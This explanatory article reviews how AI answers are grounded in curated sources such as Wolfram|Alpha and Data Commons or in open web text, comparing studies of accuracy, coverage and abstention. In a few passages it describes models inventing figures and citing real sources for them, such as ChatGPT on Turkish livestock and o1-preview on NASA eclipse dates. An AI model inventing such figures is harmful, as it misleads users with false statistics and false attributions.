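# Curated computable knowledge and open web text as the basis for AI answers

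## How an AI answer is grounded, and in what

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes answers by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model can correctly name the capital of France because the answer occurs so often in its training text. Model memory is what a model can state from its training, without looking anything up. It includes nothing from after the training ended and no record of where a fact came from. A model that hasn't reliably learned a number will often produce a plausible one in the same confident tone, an error called hallucination.

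The usual remedy is grounding, in which developers supply the model with outside material when a question is asked and have it answer from that material. Some systems query a maintained, structured source such as Wolfram|Alpha (a service that calculates answers from data its staff select), Data Commons (Google's collection of public statistics) or Wikidata (a database of facts that anyone can edit). Others run a web search and summarise the pages it returns. The choice of source affects how often the answer is right and who can tamper with it.

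### The parts of a grounded system

The most common form of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents or tables relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a typical version from English Wikipedia articles. They split the paragraphs into 500-character chunks that overlapped by 40 characters, then used a smaller model to convert each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts a search phrase in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers, and gives their text to the language model.

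Early RAG systems searched once, before the model wrote anything. Newer ones let the model decide when to make a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a search engine, calculator or database. The system then adds the program's reply to the model's input. The request is a short piece of structured text. For example, one in the July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a tool named "search" with one argument, the query "otters". The outside programs usually have an application programming interface (API), a published set of rules for what a request must contain and what form the reply will take.

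APIs differ from one source to the next, and developers used to write a separate connector for each. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives this as Anthropic's reason for releasing a common standard, MCP, in 2024. Whoever maintains a source sets up one MCP server, which any AI application that follows the standard can use. Data Commons has had a server since September 2025 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*), and developers now download the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month. The protocol standardises only the connection, so the source could be a national statistics office or a search engine for the open web.

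A structured source keeps its data in typed fields, so a program can tell a date from a percentage and calculate with either. A knowledge graph is a structured source made of statements, each linking one entity to another entity or to a value. One statement might link California to the United States, which contains it, and another might link California to its unemployment rate in a given year. Because the links are explicit, a program can follow them, and a single request can return the unemployment rate of every US county.

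### One question, two routes

If a user asks for California's unemployment rate in 2023, a model using a structured source must identify the place, measure and date, then express them in the source's vocabulary. *Statistical variables associated with places (and other entities)*, a Data Commons documentation page, shows that California is "geoId/06" and the measure is "UnemploymentRate_Person". The model, or a program acting for it, sends a request with both identifiers and "2023". The reply, in the format described in Data Commons' */v2/observation*, contains a date, a value, and the name and web address of the dataset they came from. The model then writes a sentence that includes the value.

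Query translation means turning an ordinary question into the exact request that a source accepts, and small mistakes are easy to make. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the official unemployment rates, files each series under a twenty-character code. *Local Area Unemployment Statistics (LA)*, published by the bureau, explains these codes. The code for California's statewide rate contains the letters ST, and replacing them with BS retrieves the rate for California without the Los Angeles area. The third character is S for seasonally adjusted figures and U for unadjusted ones, and annual averages exist only for the unadjusted series. Yet the adjusted California series comes first in the sample list of popular local series in the bureau's *BLS Public Data API Signatures (Version 2.0)*. A model that picks it gets monthly rates and could easily report one of them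 as the figure for the year. These mistakes don't produce error messages, because each request is valid and returns official figures, though not the ones the question called for.

Answers drawn from the open web start with a search. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic of Google Search said that the system behind Google's AI answers splits a complex question into several sub-queries, retrieves results for each in parallel, and merges them into one answer. Search ranking determines which pages the model reads. A search for California's 2023 unemployment rate can turn up at least three figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 4.8 percent in *Regional and State Unemployment* (2024) and 4.7 percent in a later table, *Unemployment Rates for States* (2025). A ranking in the trade magazine Industrial Supply, *New research shows Top 10 states with widest unemployment gaps in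 2023*, gives 4.6 percent and credits a company called FormRush. The model must also pick the right number from a table. In one table in the 2024 release, California's row lists 4.3, 4.8 and 0.5, which are the rate for 2022, the rate for 2023 and the change between them.

Commercial products often combine the routes. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above search results. The model behind them works with both Google's web ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, according to the company's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025).

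### Vetted or open, structured or prose

Sources differ in vetting, which is who may add material and who checks it, and in structure, which is the form the material takes. Describing the choice as one between curated data and the web conflates these two differences.

| | Structured data | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Vetted** | Wolfram\|Alpha | An institution's own vetted articles |
| **Open** | Wikidata | The open web |

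Data Commons belongs in the top left cell with Wolfram|Alpha because it takes its figures from census bureaus, United Nations bodies and similar institutions. Open web text, in the bottom right cell, consists of pages that nobody vetted for the service using them. Many of these pages are excellent, including the census bureaus' own releases, but the search engine has not chosen them for accuracy as an editor would.

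Vetting ought to make a record more likely to be right and a false one harder to plant. It also takes staff time, so a vetted source will usually hold less. Structure ought to help with precision. A query returns one value with its date and source attached, a program can calculate with it, and a gap in the data can at least be detected. In an example from the Data Commons documentation, a request for the male and female populations of four countries returns entries for Canada and Mexico but none for Malaysia or Singapore. Structure also requires translation, and whatever does not fit into fields is lost. In *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, a January 2023 essay that argues for the structured approach, Wolfram concedes that many things of human interest have no formal representation.

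Computability and curation can't replace each other, because a database can return a false percentage and a model can misread a carefully edited article. Wikidata, which is computable, and the vetted articles, which are curated, are useful cases because each has only one of the two properties. A benefit that appears in only one of them is therefore easier to attribute.

Sources also vary in how structured they are. The graph that Wedge and colleagues built records which sections and paragraphs each article contains and which articles link to one another, but the facts remain in the prose.

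### What has to go right

A right answer from a structured source depends on a chain of four conditions. The source must hold the fact, the query must be translated correctly, the record must be right, and the model must state it faithfully. The probability of a right answer is the product of the four, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met:

P(right) = P(held) × P(translated, if held) × P(record right, if held and translated) × P(stated faithfully, if all of these)

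An answer grounded in open web text relies on the search finding a page with an answer, the page being right, and the model reading it correctly. Pages on obscure questions tend to be both scarce and poor, so the average error rate for web pages would understate how often answers to those questions are wrong.

Losses compound at each step, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a structured source holds the facts for 50 percent of 1,000 questions, it can answer at most 500. If 80 percent of those questions are translated into correct queries, 400 remain. If 95 percent of the records retrieved are right, 380 remain, and if the model states 95 percent of those faithfully, the user gets 361 right answers. If a web search finds a page for 90 percent of the same 1,000 questions, 900 remain. If 80 percent of those pages are right, 720 remain, and if the model reads 90 percent of the right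 pages correctly, the user gets 648 right answers.

The remaining questions do not all get wrong answers, because a system can also abstain by telling the user that its sources do not contain the answer. Suppose the structured system abstains whenever the fact is missing, and that half of its bad translations return nothing while the other half return the wrong record. Suppose also that when the web system finds no suitable page, it abstains half the time and otherwise answers from an unsuitable one.

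| Outcome per 1,000 questions (invented) | Structured source | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 361 | 648 |
| Wrong | 89 | 302 |
| Abstention | 550 | 50 |

The web system gives far more right answers, but a larger share of the structured system's answers are right (80 percent, against 68 percent for the web). With one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer, the web system scores 346 and the structured system 272. The structured system scores higher once a wrong answer does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A person checking a drug dose could therefore sensibly choose a different system from a person settling a pub argument.

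Real systems show the same tension. Wedge and colleagues used that three-way scoring on 510 hard questions, such as one asking for every battle of the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and its victor. GPT-5.4, working from memory alone, got 34 percent fully right and made errors in 59 percent. With text search over the Wikipedia articles and an instruction to answer "unknown" when the material was missing, it got 11 percent fully right and 16 percent wrong, and declined nearly all the rest. Adding tools for following the graph raised these shares to 28 percent fully right and 37 percent wrong. The totals were −127 for memory, −31 for text search and −49 for text plus graph. Text search scored best despite having the fewest right answers, mainly because it declined so many questions. A finer scoring that gave credit for partly right answers put text plus graph first, with 63 points against 40.5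 for memory and 35 for text search. Wedge and colleagues acknowledge that memory probably does better here than it would elsewhere, because models train on Wikipedia.

A system that fails to retrieve a fact does not reliably abstain from answering. One of the questions was how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad. The text-search system identified the right years but failed to retrieve some of the books, and it confidently gave a total that was too low. With the graph tools, it got the number right.

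Query translation is a particular concern because grounding in open web text doesn't involve this step. Chen and Ramaswami (2024), in *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, say that how well grounding works depends on the quality of the queries the model generates. Wedge and colleagues at first let the model write its own database queries and found that it tended not to attempt complex ones. They then wrote a set of queries by hand and let the model choose among them, which also closed off one way for an attacker to extract data through the model.

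### Four measures and the meaning of "ground truth"

Four measures make it possible to compare sources as different as a statistics office and a blog.

Verifiability is how easily a person or a program can trace an answer back to a particular record and check it. It depends on provenance, the documented history of a fact from its source to the answer. A Data Commons reply can include the dataset's name and web address. A link under a web summary leads to a page, where the reader still has to find the relevant sentence and judge whether it supports the claim.

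Coverage is the share of questions that a source has the material to answer, so it always depends on the set of questions. Wedge and colleagues checked an August 2025 snapshot of Wikipedia against a benchmark of 1,315 questions and found the necessary articles for 1,207 of them, or 91.7 percent. Wikipedia would score very differently on a benchmark about local bus timetables.

Control is the power to decide what a source contains, change it, and grant or refuse access. One agency has most of that power over unemployment rate data. On the open web, authors control their pages and the search company controls the ranking, though this division can change. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announces a test of a setting that lets site owners keep their pages out of Google's AI answers.

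Exposure to poisoning is how easily an outsider can plant false material that a system will repeat. Anyone can publish a web page with an invented unemployment rate, but altering the bureau's database would require access to it or a way to corrupt the incoming data. Exposure is highest in a data void, a question with so little reliable material that a planted page has hardly any competition.

None of the four measures tests whether the source is correct. Researchers who test AI answers compare them with a "ground truth", a source that people have agreed to treat as correct when they write or mark an answer, but which may not be exactly right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is as good a source for unemployment as any, yet its 4.8 percent for California was still an estimate. The bureau used a statistical model to derive it from a household survey, a payroll survey and unemployment insurance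 records, and gave an error range of 4.5 to 5.0 at the 90 percent confidence level. A year later, after the annual revision, the figure was 4.7. A chatbot that answered 4.8 would have passed a test in 2024 and failed the same test in 2025, although the difference is well inside the error range. The bureau warns that later releases may have revised the data in its archived ones and directs readers to its databases for the latest figures, but a search engine may still return the archived release.

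A revised number replaces the old one in the same field, but a field's meaning can also change without any revision. The federal government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, and MILMI, Michigan's labour market information site, warns that state averages for 2025 therefore cover eleven months and are not strictly comparable with those of earlier years. A program that requests the 2025 annual average still gets a single number, and unless the warning is returned with it, the model has no basis for mentioning the missing month.

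## Wolfram|Alpha connected to a language model

Wolfram|Alpha, a website that opened in 2009, calculates the answer to a typed question instead of looking for a page that contains it. It combines algorithms, which are strongest in symbolic mathematics, with databases of scientific, engineering and encyclopedic facts that the company's staff select and update. Software translates the user's English into Wolfram Language, the company's programming language, and runs the code. To find the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, the code looks up the two cities' coordinates and applies an algorithm for distances on the Earth's surface. Live feeds supply changing data, such as the current temperature in Timbuktu. Because it calculates, Wolfram|Alpha can answer questions whose answers nobody has written down.

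### The argument for joining the two

Stephen Wolfram, founder of the company behind Wolfram|Alpha, argued for connecting it to ChatGPT in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had given the wrong distance from Chicago to Tokyo. Wolfram argued that a language model can repeat a distance that occurs in its training text, but can't work out a new one by generalising from other pairs of cities, because calculating the distance requires an algorithm. He also showed ChatGPT failing to calculate 3 to the power 73 (a 35-digit number) and to integrate x² cos(2x). It ranked the countries of Central America by size incorrectly, although it could state their areas.

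When asked about livestock in Turkey, ChatGPT invented figures and cited a relevant source for them. Wolfram then had it list the facts that needed checking, ran them through Wolfram|Alpha, and pasted the results back. ChatGPT rewrote the passage with the new figures. The plug-in later automated this manual grounding.

Wolfram also argued in the essay that ChatGPT could write to Wolfram|Alpha in English, as a person would, and let Wolfram|Alpha translate the request into a formal query. Most structured sources need an exact request. He predicted that bigger models would not remove the need for such a tool. Machine learning might get a task right 95 percent of the time, he wrote, but the last 5 percent tends to stay out of reach.

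A reader commented under the essay that Wolfram's examples gave two distances between Chicago and Tokyo, 6,296 and 6,313 miles. They differ by only 0.3 percent, but one of them would be wrong on a test that required four correct digits.

### How the plug-in worked

The plug-in came out on 23 March 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise when to call an outside program, and Wolfram's staff wrote the instructions for using this one. Stephen Wolfram's *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* describes two kinds of request. ChatGPT could send a question in English to a version of Wolfram|Alpha built for language models, which replied in text. It could also write a program in Wolfram Language, which the plug-in ran before returning the result or the error messages. In both cases, ChatGPT used the reply to write its answer.

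If a reply was no use, ChatGPT could simplify the question, correct the code or switch between the two. When a user asked how big Mercury is, the first reply concerned the wrong Mercury, and ChatGPT asked again. ChatGPT sometimes broke the instructions, even ones in capital letters, such as one about how to name variables. It also did not always call the plug-in when doing so could have helped. For example, it recognised a DNA sequence but sent it to Wolfram|Alpha only after the user typed "Use Wolfram".

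Users could click a box labelled "Used Wolfram" to see each request and reply, and Wolfram advised them always to do so. The box made an answer much easier to verify than one from the model's memory. In a longer task, users could still lose track of where data came from. To make a map of beef production, for example, ChatGPT got the figures from Wolfram|Alpha and then typed them into a new program without noting their source.

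### The test of summer 2023

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin and then on leave at OpenAI, wrote a set of problems before using the plug-in. While they were testing it, OpenAI released Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. Their paper, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), therefore reports results for both tools on 105 original problems, run between 28 June and 2 August. Adding Code Interpreter made the study more informative because Python comes with mathematical libraries but no curated facts.

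The problems form three sets. Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary" numerical problems, which are fiddly but need little advanced science. One is to calculate the gravitational pull between a hollow gold ball and a hollow copper one. He also wrote 53 "calculation-free" problems, which have answers such as yes or no and which a person could solve with a map or an encyclopedia. Aaronson's 20 "motivated" problems have numerical answers that someone might want to know, such as the chance that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0). Davis and Aaronson marked the answers by hand and gave some partial credit.

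| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram\|Alpha | GPT-4 with Python | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | – |
| Calculation-free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | – |

Davis and Aaronson warn that the problem sets are too small and haphazard to support statistical conclusions, and they call the absolute scores meaningless in themselves. They judged neither tool clearly better, since each solved problems that the other did not. They were confident that either one improved on GPT-4 alone, but they ran only a few problems on plain GPT-4 and say they have no experimental evidence for this.

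It is also mostly a test of calculation. GPT-4 could supply the constants for the numerical problems in the first set from memory, so Wolfram|Alpha's databases were of little use. GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha still got 23 of those 32 problems completely wrong. Davis and Aaronson attribute 16 of the 23 to a misunderstanding of the problem or a wrong analysis, which accurate calculation can't correct. One problem was to find the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. The answer is 5.6 degrees, and GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha gave 0.005.

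### Failures at the interface

Other errors arose in the exchange between the two programs, which counts against Wolfram's argument about plain English. One problem asked GPT-4 to put eleven events in order of their starting dates. GPT-4 sent Wolfram|Alpha 40 requests for the date of the Hundred Years' War, got nothing useful, and stopped without answering. Without the plug-in, GPT-4 could state the date. The Python version answered the same problem from memory and scored 0.96 out of 1. A second sorting problem had a similar outcome, and the two problems account for more than half of the gap between the tools on the calculation-free set.

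In another case, Wolfram|Alpha returned a correct distance in metres, but the problem required astronomical units (one is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). The conversion takes one division, but GPT-4 made eight calls without completing it. In a probability problem, Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction whose numerator and denominator each had more than 1,500 digits. GPT-4 could not estimate its value and did not request a decimal.

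Some calls to the tools could not have helped. In a problem on special relativity, GPT-4 sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula F = m*a and asked for F, and Wolfram|Alpha returned "a m". Similarly, the Python version entered the weights of all the gold and uranium ever mined, only to have Python return the same numbers. GPT-4 also often did tasks without the tools that the tools do perfectly. It never used either tool to sort a list, and it once treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

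Davis and Aaronson thought that fixing this interface was the central challenge in making GPT-4 reliable for college-level calculation. A separate study published that summer, *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), points to the same weakness. The researchers asked several models to solve problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics and turn their solution steps into Wolfram Language. Scores fell compared with step-by-step reasoning in words, by 6.70 percentage points for Claude 2 and 6.17 for LLaMA-2-70B. Wang and colleagues suspect that syntax errors in the code caused the drop.

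The two studies conflict less than they seem to. As Davis and Aaronson note, SciBench used its own prompts instead of the plug-in, so its models had to write exact code and could not ask in English. That experiment also did not include GPT-4, whose SciBench score rose from 30.36 to 43.22 percent when it wrote Python. Python could also introduce new errors. In one problem about the light from a hot object, GPT-4 had the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong when it worked in words, and it swapped the two wavelengths when it used Python.

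### A better model without the tool

In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It had no Wolfram plug-in. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports 24 of 32 correct answers on the arbitrary set, 48 of 53 on the calculation-free set and 18 of 20 on the motivated set.

These scores are probably a little high. The problems and answers had been online for a year, so o1-preview may have trained on them, although Davis doubts that this mattered much. He ran only three of twelve similar problems about cities and credited the model with all twelve. He also describes slips in two arbitrary problems but leaves those problems off his list of wrong answers. But even with much stricter marking, o1-preview would score far above the 8.25 that GPT-4 scored with Wolfram|Alpha.

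The city problems help to explain the difference. Each names three cities and asks whether a route through them in that order runs clockwise. In 2023 GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha for all twelve and got five right, no better than tossing a coin. On the three that Davis ran, o1-preview applied a standard formula for the area of a polygon to the cities' latitudes and longitudes, and the sign of the result gives the direction. The coordinates were easy to obtain in both years, but the newer model had a method for using them.

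Davis changed both the model and the tool, so his result can't show what Wolfram|Alpha would have added to o1-preview. But it weakens the original case for the tool, which rested largely on the claim that language models could not do certain calculations. Most of o1-preview's remaining errors were spatial, such as failing to account for the fact that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon can't see the Earth.

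One problem was to count the total lunar eclipses between Jules Verne's death and the first Moon landing. The model listed dates and cited NASA's eclipse page as the source, but the dates bore no relation to NASA's. A curated source should prevent this kind of error, but GPT-4 with access to Wolfram|Alpha had also failed on this problem in 2023, when Davis and Aaronson described its attempt as "completely lost".

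OpenAI closed the plug-in system in April 2024, before the second test. Users had depended on both companies for the connection, and OpenAI could end it alone. Davis knew of no remaining way to connect a GPT-4 model to Wolfram|Alpha, but a note on Wolfram's original announcement directs readers to a replacement, a customised version of ChatGPT called Wolfram GPT.

A model may not notice that it has lost a tool. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed the tools needed for 575 tasks and asked models whether they had the right ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 6 percent of the time.

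### Ten problems that need reference data

The most favourable measurement of Wolfram|Alpha comes from questions that require looking up a precise value. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a system around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that, without Wolfram|Alpha, scored above the median gold medallist on the theory problems of that year's International Physics Olympiad. They then wrote ten more problems that call for expert reference data and ran the system on them with and without Wolfram|Alpha.

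| Correct to | Without Wolfram\|Alpha | With Wolfram\|Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three significant digits | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Four significant digits | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

One problem asks for the specific enthalpy of water, a measure of its energy content, at a given high temperature and pressure. The reference answer is 2,868.6 kilojoules per kilogram. The system gave 3,046.2 from memory, which is 6 percent too high, and 2,869.0 with Wolfram|Alpha. Another problem asks for the energy of a particular X-ray that copper emits. The system's answer from memory was wrong only in the fourth digit, an error that many users would miss but a laboratory calibrating an instrument might notice.

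Qiu and colleagues used only ten problems and chose ones whose answers are easiest to get from standard references or from Wolfram|Alpha itself, so a large gain was likely. They say that such facts require a web search or an expert database, but they did not test a web search. The experiment is good evidence that curated reference data beat a model's memory on questions of this type, but it gives no reason to prefer Wolfram|Alpha to a published table that a search engine could find.

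### Computation-augmented generation

On 23 February 2026 the company launched a set of products called Foundation Tool. Stephen Wolfram calls the method behind them computation-augmented generation (CAG) in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. The name is modelled on retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches existing documents, whereas in CAG a program calculates new material during the conversation. The 2023 plug-in already worked this way, so the main advance is that more systems can use it.

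Developers can connect a language model to Wolfram's tools in three ways. The simplest is an MCP server, which does not depend on one chatbot company's plug-in system. Wolfram also sells a language model already combined with the tool, which developers can use in place of an ordinary model. The third option is to buy the parts separately. According to a Wolfram support page, one part suggests how to write Wolfram Language code, another runs the code, and two more return Wolfram|Alpha's results and factual data as text.

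On its product page, Wolfram promises "accurate computed results, not hallucinations" and curated data instead of material scraped from websites. It says that each answer comes with the exact code that produced it, and that a cheaper model is often enough for customers' needs. Neither this page nor the launch essay includes test results.

The promise about hallucination holds for at most one of the conditions for a correct answer. A flawless calculation can be about the planet Mercury when the user meant the element, and the model can still misreport a correct result. The statement about the data is more plausible as a defence against poisoning, but customers have to rely on the company's own account of how it checks its entries.

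The company publishes the Wolfram LLM Benchmarking Project, which tests whether language models can turn the English instructions for exercises in Stephen Wolfram's introductory textbook into working Wolfram Language code. This measures query translation, which was the weak point in 2023. It does not measure whether people get better answers with the Foundation Tool than without it, and nobody appears to have published an independent test that does.

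### Evidence from similar tools

The closest substitute is a study of SageMath, a free program for symbolic mathematics that overlaps with the mathematical side of Wolfram Language. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 AI systems on 133 research-level problems, once without tools and once with up to 15 calls to SageMath or its documentation. Every system did better with the tools. The average gain was 9.7 percentage points, ranging from 1.5 for Kimi K2.7 to 27.8 for Qwen 3.7-Max. GPT-5.5, the best system, solved 90 problems without tools (67.7 percent) and 100 with them (75.2 percent).

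Not all of this improvement comes from SageMath. The runs with tools also had different instructions and used at least four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and Snopov and Magai say they can't separate these effects. They also picked problems suited to computation. Still, the results suggest that strong models continue to benefit from mathematical software.

The interface had improved much by then, at least for the best models. GPT-5.5 made 35 calls that ended in a programming error across all 133 problems, fewer than the 40 failed requests GPT-4 had made about one war. It usually finished within three or four rounds, and Snopov and Magai think the strongest models mostly used the tool to check answers they had already reached. Weaker models still made many of these errors. DeepSeek 3.2 made 459, many because it referred to variables from an earlier call that SageMath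 no longer held. The models solved four problems only when working without tools.

Tools can make small models less accurate. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models in five subjects. Tools helped when a program could answer the question outright. Compared with answering directly, accuracy rose by 23 to 56 percentage points on questions about molecules, such as how many atoms one contains, and by 11 to 24 points on questions about networks of linked points. In mathematics and financial tables, the tools returned only intermediate values, and most models did worse than when they reasoned without tools. Some models also called a tool or ignored it depending on how the question was worded, much as ChatGPT had passed over the DNA sequence.

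### What is left for Wolfram|Alpha to do

Routine calculation is now a weak reason to use a specialised product. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. GPT-5.5 scored 97.6 percent by writing ordinary Python, and across the models, writing code improved scores only modestly over working the answer out in words. The remaining errors in strong models came mainly from poor judgement, such as applying a familiar method where the conditions of the problem ruled it out. Sending the calculation to Wolfram|Alpha would not correct a wrong choice of method.

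Language models have more trouble with harder computation. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) covers questions that call for a geochemistry simulator, a program that models chemical reactions in water. Without the simulator, none of the models tested got more than 46.2 percent right, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 32.9 percent. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the latter without its extended reasoning. However, specialists in such fields already have their own software, and a model that writes good code can run it directly. Wolfram offers one connection to many subjects, which is a real convenience for a general chatbot but a smaller one for a chemist.

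The stronger remaining case for Wolfram|Alpha is its curated data. A model cannot get the fourth digit of a copper emission line by reasoning better, or by writing Python unless a library includes the value. The code attached to each answer also lets readers who can follow it see which quantity the model requested. Both advantages are much narrower than the one Wolfram described in 2023, and the only direct measurement of the curated data's advantage is a set of ten problems.

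The obvious alternative for such facts is now a model that can search the web and run code. A fair test would run one current model with those two abilities, then with the Foundation Tool in place of web search, on questions that neither company had chosen. It would have to count abstentions and wrong answers separately, because a database with no entry for a substance should return nothing, while a web search will nearly always return something.

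## Google's Data Commons as a source of statistics

Data Commons does much less calculating than Wolfram|Alpha. Google built it so that one kind of request could retrieve statistics that many agencies had already published. Its developers have also measured how well language models use it.

Most of the collection is data points, each giving the value of one variable for one place on one date. Toor and Mathur (2026), in *Unifying public and private data*, put the total at more than 400 billion, from over 100 providers such as the World Bank, Eurostat and the US Census Bureau. The subjects include population, the economy, health, agriculture and the environment. Data Commons takes only figures already aggregated for a place or an institution, not records about individuals. Google Search also uses Data Commons. According to Data Commons, a search for the life expectancy of Vietnam returns one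 of its graphs as the top result.

### One vocabulary for many agencies

Public agencies publish statistics in different file formats, with different codes, dates and boundaries. *Data Commons* (Guha, Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) gives the example of health officials who want to predict which US hospitals a hotter climate will overwhelm. The climate projections are for squares on a grid, while the illness and census figures are for counties, census tracts or cities. To compare them, the officials have to find the files, learn how each one represents its variables, and convert the data to matching areas. Google's team does this work once for all users.

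The Data Commons team gives each place, disease or institution a single identifier and rewrites every dataset in shared terms. These terms extend Schema.org, an open vocabulary that millions of websites use to label their contents. One agency's table may have a column headed "Type 2 diabetes" while another uses the medical code E11. In *Why Does MCP Matter?* (Smooke, 2025), Prem Ramaswami, the head of Data Commons, explains that both end up under the same entity. The team also breaks variables into parts. For example, the number of Hispanic women is a count of entities of type "person" with the gender "female" and the race "Hispanic".

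The vetting applies to publishers, and the team does not vouch for each number. Data Commons' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the service "cannot ensure accuracy" and leaves the choice between datasets to the user. Ramaswami told Smooke that the team does not judge particular values and wants disagreements between sources to be visible. This policy is reasonable for a researcher comparing charts, but when a chatbot requests a single figure, software usually picks the source, and the user may never learn that another agency published a different number. Data Commons also relies on Wikidata for some of its place codes, according to Guha and colleagues. In principle, a mistake in Wikidata could attach a correct figure to the wrong district.

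### Where the data is

Guha and colleagues counted the variables available at three geographical levels in 2023. The figures outside the United States are averages for countries with at least five million people.

| | Whole country | States or provinces | Counties or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 146,000 | 121,000 | 98,500 |
| Europe | 11,810 | 2,045 | 1,505 |
| South America | 9,498 | 210 | 334 |
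| Rest of North America | 9,133 | 191 | 429 |
| Africa | 8,898 | 15 | 410 |
| Asia | 8,456 | 273 | 550 |
| Oceania | 8,195 | 77 | 477 |

US counties had 240 times as many variables as districts in the average African country. The counts exaggerate the difference in subject matter, because each breakdown by age, sex or race counts as a separate variable. Even so, Data Commons is far more likely to have no data for a question about a district in Ghana than for one about a county in Ohio.

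Much of the gap comes from what governments publish. Guha and colleagues say that in many cases the missing data for the Global South is not available, and that India and Lebanon had delayed or stopped their censuses to avoid political trouble. The choice of sources probably adds to the gap. Six of the fourteen sources of economic data the paper names are US government bodies. Several of these publish figures for individual counties, while the World Bank and similar organisations mostly publish one figure per country.

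Ramaswami told Smooke in October 2025 that coverage was deepest for the United States, followed by India and then the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Coverage was thinner elsewhere, and the team was working to close the gap. In July 2026, Data Commons' *Data coverage* still described US coverage as the most extensive. The United Nations may help. *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the UN introduced a replacement for its old statistics portal in September 2026, built on the Data Commons software, and that 26 UN bodies have promised to use it. But UN statistics are mostly national, so they will help less with questions about districts.

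### A query beside every figure

In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, a set of experimental models that retrieve statistics from Data Commons. Google made them by fine-tuning (further training) its freely downloadable Gemma models on a few hundred examples. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for retrieving the statistics.

In retrieval-interleaved generation (RIG), the model writes a query beside each statistic in its answer. In Chen and Ramaswami's example, an ordinary model would write only that California's population is 39 million, while the RIG model adds the question "What is the population of California?" next to the figure. To train the model to do this, the researchers collected about 400 answers that contained statistics and had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, insert the questions. They then rewrote by hand the ones that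 broke the rules.

The queries are in English because Data Commons has millions of variables and relations, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that teaching a model all the identifiers would cost too much and probably make it worse at other things. A separate program translates the queries instead.

This program first splits the question into parts. It finds the variable by comparing embeddings, so the wording need not match exactly, and it finds the place by matching names. It uses hand-written text patterns to detect an attribute such as a ranking, a comparison or a rate of change. It then looks up the identifiers for the variable and the place, and fits the parts to one of a fixed set of templates. For example, "How many auto thefts in Palo Alto" fits the template "How many XX in YY". Finally, the program sends the corresponding request to the Data Commons API, which typically returns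 one number.

In Google's paper, the user sees both the model's number and the retrieved one. In Chen and Ramaswami's account, also from Google, the retrieved number replaces the model's, which is riskier if the retrieved number is wrong. They also point out that the model never processes the new value. If it has concluded from its own figures that one county is poorer than another, correcting the figures doesn't change the conclusion.

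### Tables first, then the answer

The second method is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model breaks the user's question into simpler ones that Data Commons can handle, such as "What is the per country life expectancy?" The same translation program turns these into requests, but Data Commons now returns whole tables. Gemini 1.5 Pro then receives the original question and the tables, so it can reason from the retrieved figures when it writes the answer.

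The tables can be very large because a broad comparison may need many years of data for 194 countries. Across a set of machine-written questions, the input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000. The method therefore needs a long-context model, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could accept two million tokens of input.

The researchers also tried listing every Data Commons variable in the prompt, so that the model would request only variables that exist. This worked much worse. Some questions had hardly any relevant variables, while others, such as one about the "healthiest countries", matched too many, and the model chose badly among them.

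### Results on 101 questions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote 101 test questions by hand. Ninety-six were about public statistics, ranging from the number of US households with someone over 65 to a search for counties whose population resembles that of the whole country. The other five, such as a request for a haiku, tested whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' other abilities.

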